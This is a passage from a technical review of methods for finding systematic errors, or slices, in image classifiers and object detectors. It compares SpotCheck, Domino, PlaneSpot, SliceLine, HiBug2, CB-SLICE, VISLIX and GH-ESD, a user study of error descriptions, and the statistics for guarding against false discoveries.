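| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

On COCO, even PlaneSpot missed more than half of the planted errors despite the looser thresholds. Spotlight fell from second place to third, and its discovery rate dropped by more than 80%. Plumb and colleagues advise against treating the SpotCheck rates as estimates of what a method would achieve on realistic images. They put more trust in the trends, which mostly appeared in both tests.

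### What makes a systematic error hard to find

Every method found a smaller share of the errors when a model had more of them, partly because the methods merge separate errors into one group. On SpotCheck, 57% of the images in errors that PlaneSpot missed were in groups that mixed several planted errors, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues examined PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten models with the most merging. In eight of them, a person could easily see the errors as separate clusters, so the merging came from the clustering step and not the embedding. *Domino*'s settings mostly avoid the problem of multiple errors because each is built around a single planted problem.

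More specific errors are also harder to find. In SpotCheck, most features take one of two values at random, so each feature added to an error's definition roughly halves the number of images that match it. Spotlight was the only method that did not get worse as the number of features rose from five to seven, but on COCO it too did worse on more specific errors.

The kind of feature also matters. All the methods did worse when an error depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. This may be because recording a square's position does little to help a network that has to recognize squares anywhere.

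The best embedding depended on the images. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the tested model's own features instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80. SpotCheck's images are drawings of coloured shapes, which are probably unlike most of CLIP's training data. But on photographs, *Domino* found that CLIP raised the average precision-at-10 by nearly 15 points over the trained model's own features. CLIP's advantage was much smaller for correlation slices, where the model has to represent the misleading attribute to rely on it.

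Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 separate SpotCheck models:

| Method and setting | Values tried | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight, minimum share of the data in a group | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
| Domino, weight on errors $\gamma$ | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
| PlaneSpot, weight on confidence $w$ | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87 |

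A team with a real model has no planted errors to tune on, and a poor choice of settings could make it miss almost half of the errors it would otherwise find. There is also not always one best value. Spotlight averaged the same with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two settings differed in how well they found broad and specific errors. Running a method at several settings and comparing the groups is therefore safer than relying on the default.

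### What people conclude from the groups

These groups are meant to let a person say where the model fails, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested whether people can. The experimenters trained a ResNet-18 on COCO without planting any failures. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and took the top four groups for each object. For comparison, they made groups by picking misclassified images at random.

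Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of images without knowing which method had produced each group. For each group, a student saw 20 images, wrote one description of where the model does badly, and marked the images that matched it. Three students saw each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 descriptions.

To test a description, the experimenters used CLIP to rank images of the object by how well they matched the text. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing which method had produced the description or whether the model was right on the images. A description counted as correct if accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below accuracy on 100 typical images of the object. They found at least the required 15 matching images for 136 descriptions.

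Descriptions based on random errors were correct 35% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard errors of about 7 to 8 points, because each student wrote several descriptions and up to three descriptions were about the same group.

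Random errors led to a correct description a third of the time, perhaps partly because the test compared the matching images with the most typical pictures of the class. The model recognized broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical broccoli pictures but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures, so a description could pass even if the model did no worse on the matching images than on broccoli in general. The experimenters chose this comparison because CLIP also tends to pick clear, typical views when it searches for images that match a description. They also tried two alternatives, and the table gives the percentage of correct descriptions for each.

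| How the experimenters tested descriptions | All | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images against typical images of the object | 51 | 35 | 49 | 73 |
| Matching images against all images of the object | 37 | 20 | 41 | 53 |
| Images that fit the description better than the object's name alone, against all images | 68 | 48 | 67 | 89 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but the overall share of correct descriptions ranges from 37% to 68%. The search in the last row found many more matching images, but they were harder for the model. In a trial with five descriptions, the model was right on 30% of the matching images from this search and 47% of those from the original one. The study is therefore better evidence that Domino helps than of how often people's descriptions are correct.

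Even the ranking may favour Domino slightly. The experimenters searched for matching images in the same collection that the methods had used, so the test may have included some images the students had already seen. This would be more likely with Domino because it forms its groups with CLIP, which also ranked the images.

### Coherent groups and conflicting descriptions

Students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 for random errors. But for the two discovery methods, the number of matching images had almost no relation to whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Among descriptions that matched at least 15 images, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions from these methods. Earlier studies had often treated this kind of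 match as evidence that a method works.

The selection effect explains how this can happen. A method can fill a group with misclassified pictures of giraffes standing next to people, and everyone may agree on what the pictures show. But the model's overall accuracy on giraffes next to people also depends on the pictures of them that the method left out.

The students also often disagreed with each other. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. The count was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two judges thought so, and only one judge thought so for 22 of the 48 pairs counted this way. Different descriptions of the same group can both be right, since a model can do badly on both dark pictures and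 distant objects. A team could have several people describe each group independently and test all the different descriptions.

The students were not experts on the images, though recognizing giraffes and broccoli takes little expertise. A radiologist looking at X-rays might notice attributes that a computer scientist would miss, but the study provides no comparable evidence for such users.

### How far planted errors stand in for natural ones

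Planted errors can be much more extreme than natural ones. SpotCheck's networks were almost always wrong on images with planted errors, whereas in the tennis-racket example from the students' instructions, accuracy was 41% on images without people and 87% on images with them. Plumb and colleagues tried gentler ways of planting errors on 50 other SpotCheck models. When they mislabeled half of the chosen images instead of all of them, 36 models learned the intended errors, and when they mislabeled 30%, only 5 did. When they removed all the chosen images from training, none of the models did markedly worse on that kind of image. For example, a network that had never seen orange striped squares next to text could still recognize the square.

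In such simple drawings, a gap in the training data was not enough to cause an error, although missing data is one of the most common explanations for natural errors. The benchmark therefore tests how well methods find errors caused by systematic mislabelling. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural errors look different in the feature space.

Tests with planted errors may be too easy or too hard. A sharp boundary between right and wrong answers should make a planted error easier to find, but on real photographs, natural errors compete with the planted ones for places among the returned groups and are scored as distractions. These tests may also credit the wrong error. If a model does badly on "elephants with people" only because it fails when the elephant is far away, the planted description passes the check even though it is too broad.

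The two approaches also rank the methods differently. PlaneSpot found more planted errors than Domino on COCO, but in a user study on the same collection, Domino led to more correct descriptions of natural errors. Neither result is decisive, because Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a COCO model had just one broad planted error, and the gap in the user study narrowly missed statistical significance. Even so, planted benchmarks alone aren't enough to choose a method for a real model.

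More recent work has not settled the question. In 2025, Yu and colleagues still used *Domino*'s planted settings for their main comparison. *HiBug2* (2025) introduces a method based on combinations of image tags. It reports finding no standard way to evaluate slice discovery and states that error slices "have no ground truths". *GH-ESD* comes closer to natural errors by using slices that experts annotated from the real failures of object detectors and a segmentation model. The user study dates from 2023 and used a small network, so its percentages may not hold for current vision models, whose remaining errors could be harder to describe.

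### Testing a description on fresh images

A team using any method can test each description before acting on it. Suppose a method run on the road images returns 50 pictures, 45 of which the model got wrong, and the team describes them as "wet roads at night". The team then draws 100 other pictures of wet roads at night at random, without looking at the model's outputs, and finds 27 failures. The model does fail more often on wet roads at night, since 27% is far above the 5% failure rate for the whole pool, but this is much lower than the 90% in the returned group. If the team had found only 5 failures, the same rate as in the whole pool, it would have dropped the description.

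Testing a description on too few fresh images can make it look like a real failure when it isn't. Suppose a model is 75% accurate both on a class and on the images that fit a description, so the description doesn't identify a failure. With 15 fresh images, there is about a 6% chance that accuracy in the sample falls more than 20 points below 75%. A team that tested 60 such descriptions would expect three or four to look like real failures by chance. With 40 images per description, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

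How the team finds the images also matters, as the three versions of the user study's test show. Taking the top results of a text search favours pictures that are typical of the description or of the object. If it can, the team should collect a larger set of candidates, have a person mark those that fit the description, and draw the test images at random from the marked ones. It also has to decide what counts as fitting. For "people feeding a giraffe", the experimenters accepted a picture only if it showed a person and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had food in its mouth.

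Fresh images can also show that a description is too broad. Earlier research had suggested that an ImageNet classifier relies on human hands to recognize tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. The natural conclusion is that it does badly on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues looked at a map of the model's features and suspected something narrower. They collected 40 new pictures of each kind from a web search:

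| New pictures of tench | Correct |
|---|---|
| Held by people | 40 of 40 |
| In a net | 39 of 40 |
| Underwater | 35 of 40 |

The model had little trouble with tench in nets, so the absence of people was not the main problem. If the kind of picture made no difference, at least five of the six mistakes would fall among the underwater pictures only about 1.5% of the time. The model was still right on 88% of the underwater pictures, so the weakness was much milder than the original description implied. Another low-confidence cluster on the same map consisted of mislabeled images, which more training data on fish would not have fixed.

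People in the user study asked for this kind of check while they were still writing their hypotheses. One wanted to retrieve other images "to see how good my label (hypothesis) was". *VISLIX* (2025) describes an interactive tool for object detectors that makes such checks easier by combining slice discovery with searches in ordinary language. The researchers who ran the user study suggest that tools should also retrieve counter-evidence: images that fit the description but that the model gets right. A person who has just thought of an explanation is likely to look for more failures that fit it.

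Several confirmed slices can share one underlying fault. In a *HiBug2* experiment, repairing the model on one slice also improved it on others that shared some of its tags. But Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing one systematic error often made others worse. After a repair, a team should therefore use fresh images to retest every description it has confirmed, including those for slices it did not try to repair.

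## Finding slices from named attributes and individual objects

A program can also record named attributes for every image before searching for slices, then look for combinations of attributes on which the model does badly. Each slice it finds already has a description, such as "wet roads at night", and the images in a slice don't have to be close together in a feature space.

### Searching combinations of attributes

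Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, developed a search of this kind for tables, in which each row is an example and each column an attribute. A slice is a combination of column values, such as "night" and "wet road". Its score is

$$\text{sc}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

where $\bar e_S$ is the average error on the slice, $\bar e$ is the average over all $n$ examples, and $|S|$ is the size of the slice. The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises small slices, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The search returns the highest-scoring slices with a positive score. By default, it ignores slices with fewer than 32 examples or less than 1% of the data.

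In the invented pool of 10,000 road images, the model fails on 5% of all images and on 25% of the 600 images of wet roads at night. Another slice has 100 images, and the model fails on 50 of them. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the wet-road slice scores 2.0 and the smaller slice scores −1.8. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the order reverses, and they score 3.8 and 7.9. The pseudocode in *SliceLine* lists 0.5 as the default, but at that value no slice can have a positive score, because the slice would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset.

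The program starts with single attributes and adds one at a time. Adding a condition can never make a slice larger, so if only 80 images show a tram, no combination that includes a tram can reach the minimum of 100. With 30 attributes, this lets the program skip 406 combinations of three. Adding a condition can't increase the number of failures either, but it can increase the failure rate. A model may fail on 8% of night images and 7% of wet roads, but on 25% of wet roads at night, so the program can't discard night images just because their failure rate is modest. It uses the sizes and errors of the broader slices that contain a combination to calculate the highest score the combination could reach. It skips the combination if that score isn't positive or can't beat the best slices found so far. The result is exact because no skipped combination could have been among the best slices, whereas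 Sagadeeva and Boehm note that earlier methods relied on heuristics.

Photographs rarely come with such a table, so *HiBug2* fills one in with GPT-4V, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. The attributes describe the main object, the background, or the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. To find attributes peculiar to a dataset, HiBug2 shows GPT-4V pairs of images and asks how they differ. It also asks what would make the task difficult, for example what could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT-4V then gives every image one value, called a tag, for each attribute. The whole method takes about 30 minutes for 10,000 images, with 50 queries running in parallel.

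HiBug2's search extends a combination of attributes only if at least 10 images match it. For combinations of four attributes, the search ran about 510 times as fast as checking each combination separately. After the search, HiBug2 drops any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains it.

*HiBug2* counts a slice as an error slice if the model's performance on it is 0.2 below its overall performance. On pictures of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, it found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18, each defined by three attributes. Some descriptions suggest plausible causes. The ResNet-18 had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears. BLIP, a general-purpose vision-language model, tended to mislabel black bears as sloth bears when a man-made object such as a zoo fence was in the picture.

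For the object detector YOLOv8, the search found 4,808 error slices in 2,481 street images, almost twice as many slices as images. The slices can't all be separate problems. If a model does badly at night, "night, no pedestrian, clean road" and hundreds of similar combinations may also qualify as error slices.

The better evidence that the tags are informative comes from using them to choose new training data. Adding 500 images that matched the worst slices raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on separate test images from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% after adding 500 random images. Concentrating on a single slice was less successful. After training on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, the network did much better on that slice, but its accuracy on images from unrelated slices fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.

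### How many slices look bad by chance

Thirty yes-or-no attributes give $30 \times 29 \times 28 / 6 = 4{,}060$ combinations of three. Suppose a model fails on 5% of images and its failures are unrelated to these attributes. The table shows how many of the 4,060 slices would still have a failure rate more than 20 percentage points above average if all slices were the same size.

| Images in each slice | Failures needed | Slices expected to qualify by chance |
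|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 47 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 9 | 0.08 |

These figures count only slices where all three answers are "yes". Allowing "no" as well gives 32,480 slices and eight times as many false alarms. False alarms are also more common with less accurate models. At the bear classifier's 78% accuracy, about 5% of ten-image slices would pass the 20-point rule by chance.

A minimum slice size is therefore a simple protection against false discoveries. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that large minimum sizes, a short list of results and manual inspection make such discoveries unlikely. Their argument is reasonable for their defaults, but Sliceline, a Python library that implements the method, lowers the default minimum to 10 examples. A high minimum, however, would hide a real problem that affects only 20 images in the pool.

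A team can also require stronger evidence when it tests more slices. For each slice, it calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing at least that many failures if the slice had the ordinary failure rate. In a slice of 40 images, 5 failures give a p-value just under 0.05, the usual limit for a single planned test. The Bonferroni correction divides this limit by the number of tests. For 4,060 tests, the limit becomes about 0.000012, and the same slice would need 11 failures to fall below it.

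The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it controls the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted slices instead of trying to prevent even one. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

It then accepts the first $k$ slices. If 100 slices pass, the limit is about 0.0012, and 8 failures in 40 images are enough to meet it. Overlapping slices complicate the guarantee because their results are not independent. Testing a few chosen descriptions on fresh images avoids most of this problem, since the team then corrects only for those few tests.

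### Slices in a model's own concepts

HiBug2's tags come from a model unrelated to the one being tested, so BLIP's errors may coincide with zoo fences without being caused by them. *CB-SLICE* instead looks for slices based on the concepts that the tested model uses to reach its answer.

This requires a concept bottleneck model. The first part of the model predicts concepts from the image, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a photograph of a skin lesion, and the second part predicts the class from those concept predictions alone. Developers can therefore overwrite one concept and see how the class probabilities change.

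CB-SLICE begins with the misclassified images. For each concept $i$, with predicted probability $\hat c_i$, it computes the expected effect of overwriting it:

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat y)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's class probabilities, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the probabilities after setting the concept to absent or present. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program keeps the concepts with the largest average effect for each class, then clusters the misclassified images in a feature space where each coordinate is the model's score for one of these named concepts. The clustering also favours groups whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts.

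The names help separate errors in predicting concepts from errors in choosing a class based on those concepts. One test model read two handwritten digits and added them. In one slice, it mistook a 3 on the right for a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6, so the concept prediction was at fault. In other slices, the model predicted the important concepts correctly but still chose the wrong class, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. In the data for a model that classified faces as male or female, about 1.5% of men and about 22% of women had blond hair without a big nose.

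The table gives precision-at-10 for known errors, the same measure that *Domino* used for planted slices. All methods analysed the same concept bottleneck models.

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

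The concept labels for each dataset included the attributes behind the known errors, such as the background of a bird photograph. The results therefore don't show how well CB-SLICE would find errors that depend on an unlabelled attribute. *CB-SLICE* acknowledges that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels, and the bird dataset alone had 112 labels besides the background.

A team with an ordinary network would first have to train a concept bottleneck model. The team can build one on top of its existing network, but the slices then describe the new model's errors, which may differ from the original's.

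### One missed object among many

A detector might find nineteen of the twenty cars in a street scene. Counting the whole image as a failure exaggerates the problem in crowded scenes. If a detector misses each car independently 5% of the time, it misses at least one in 64% of images with twenty cars. Averaging over the image makes the missed car hard to notice among the detected ones. Either way, a tag for the whole image doesn't identify which car the detector missed.

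*VISLIX* embeds each missed object and each false detection separately. It crops the image once to the object's box and once to a region twice that size, because the surroundings may explain the error. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and only the larger crop showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. For each region, it takes three slightly different crops, embeds them with BLIP-2 (a successor to BLIP) and averages the results. It then joins the two averages into one list of numbers for each error and clusters the errors using these lists.

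The program then searches for correct detections near each cluster to estimate how often the detector is right in that region. To describe a cluster, one model answers questions about the crops, while another generates follow-up questions and summarises the answers.

For a car detector, VISLIX produced 13 slices, including errors at airports, beside buses and around motorcycles. ConceptSlicer, an older tool that searches combinations of predefined object names, found only these three themes. VISLIX also found errors on overlapping cars and on cars displayed with their bonnets open, which ConceptSlicer had no names for.

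*VISLIX* also lists snow among the conditions that ConceptSlicer missed, but an expert found that slice with a text search. It had 5 false detections and 8 missed cars, and its precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply only 3 correct detections. These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the search covers explanations that exist only for errors, and the program adds correct detections only if they are close to an error in the feature space.

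The generated explanations can also be wrong. For one group of partly hidden dogs, the summary incorrectly described the detector as mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog. For very small chairs, the language model treated tiny detections as large parts of the scene, and telling it how little of the picture they covered made little difference.

### Proposing, grounding and verifying a hypothesis

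*GH-ESD*, from Apple, starts with sentences instead of clusters, so it can express relations that tags lose. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" match a bicycle half hidden by a wall with someone standing nearby, but the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person" does not.

The method works in a cycle:

1. A language model receives a short description of the task and proposes conditions that could cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". The program also collects captions of regions in the dataset and turns recurring details into further hypotheses.
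2. A vision-language model receives an image, the coordinates of one region and a hypothesis, and answers whether the region fits. From its internal scores for "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, the program computes a matching score:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

3. The program checks whether errors become more common as the matching score rises. It discards regions with scores of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest, and fits a straight line to the errors in each of a series of overlapping windows. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

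The last test can be very lenient. In a window of five regions with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error on the highest-scoring region gives a slope of 20. A stricter version requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between matching scores and errors, with a p-value below 0.05. It did about as well (an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.77), so a team would lose nothing by using it. *GH-ESD* also reports that its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

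To evaluate such methods, the same paper introduces GESD, a benchmark of about 12,000 everyday, street and face images. The researchers collected errors from four object detectors and a segmentation model. Three of the researchers studied these errors and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, such as "closed umbrella missed". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the definitions. The table shows precision-at-5, precision-at-10 and precision-at-20 for the detection slices. FACTS is a clustering method for whole images that the researchers adapted, and HiBug is the predecessor of HiBug2.

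| Method | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2, same language model as GH-ESD | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

On the segmentation slices, GH-ESD averaged 0.805 for the first 10, with no competing method for comparison. It found some members of 20 of the 21 slices. For detection, it proposed 102 candidate slices, compared with 3,666 for HiBug2.

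GESD is easier than a real project in one respect, because the researchers replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with the correct answers, leaving errors only in those slices. This may explain why some slices score highly despite a wrong description, which would lead a team that believed it to collect the wrong images. For the slice "person in the car missed", 9 of the first 10 members were correct, but the matching hypothesis was "out of focus person". For aeroplanes whose outlines the model drew too large when something was in front of them, 9 of 10 were again correct, but the match was "airplanes with custom paint jobs".

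Giving more weight to images with bicycles partly hidden by people raised a bicycle detector's average precision from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images. But the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, which may account for some of the gain.

### What a tagger cannot name

These methods depend less on the shape of clusters, but embeddings still limit them to some extent. A vision-language model also converts an image into numbers before it answers, and it can't recover details lost in that conversion. Querying the model directly can still recover more detail than comparing embeddings. When *GH-ESD* matched hypotheses on one image collection, precision-at-10 was 0.51 with SigLIP, which compares image and text embeddings, and 0.69 with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

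Tagging errors can hide a high failure rate when an attribute is rare. *HiBug2* argues that occasional errors are unlikely to matter because a few wrong tags barely change a slice's average, but this holds only for common attributes. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 road images have some attribute, and the model fails on 80 of them, or 40%. A tagger finds 90% of the 200 images but also wrongly tags 5% of the others. The tagged slice then has 180 correct members and 490 wrong ones. Its failure rate is about 14%, which is too low to pass the 20-point rule.

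Errors that the tagger shares with the tested model are more harmful because they hide failures. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 100 cyclists at night. If the tagger tags all 60 cyclists that the detector found but only 10 of the 40 it missed, the measured failure rate in the slice "cyclist at night" is 10 of 70, or 14%, instead of 40%. GH-ESD reduces this risk by giving the vision-language model the true location of each missed object, although the model must still recognise the condition there.

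An attribute that has not been named cannot define a slice. Suppose one camera in a fleet starts producing images with a faint vertical line, which makes the road model misread lane markings. HiBug2's whole-image attributes cover common faults such as blur and noise, but probably nothing this specific. Comparing pairs of images might reveal the line if GPT-4V can detect it and the sampled pairs include it. VISLIX embeds only objects and their immediate surroundings, so it would miss a line elsewhere in the frame. A table of recorded facts about each image could work better. If it includes the camera's serial number, SliceLine can find that one camera has a high error rate, and an engineer can then look for the reason.

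A car carried on the back of a truck is a different kind of case, because it is easy to describe in ordinary words. Suppose 1,000 road images contain a car and a truck, and in 20 of them the truck is carrying the car. If the model fails on 12 of those 20 and on 5% of the rest, the slice "car and truck" has a failure rate of about 6%, almost the same as the whole pool. More tags for colour, weather or visibility wouldn't show which vehicle is on top.

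GH-ESD can test "a car carried by a truck", but only if a model generates it as a hypothesis. On the GESD detection slices, hypotheses based on the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 alone, and those based on the dataset scored 0.21. The method therefore relies heavily on the language model's ability to anticipate problems. Its one complete miss in segmentation was a surfboard on land, an ordinary object in an unexpected place that people described easily. VISLIX could group carried cars without a name for them if there were enough to form a cluster.

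A team can check for such gaps by counting the failures that no confirmed slice covers. If slices built from named attributes cover 300 of the 500 failures in the road pool, people still have to look at the other 200, starting with a random sample.
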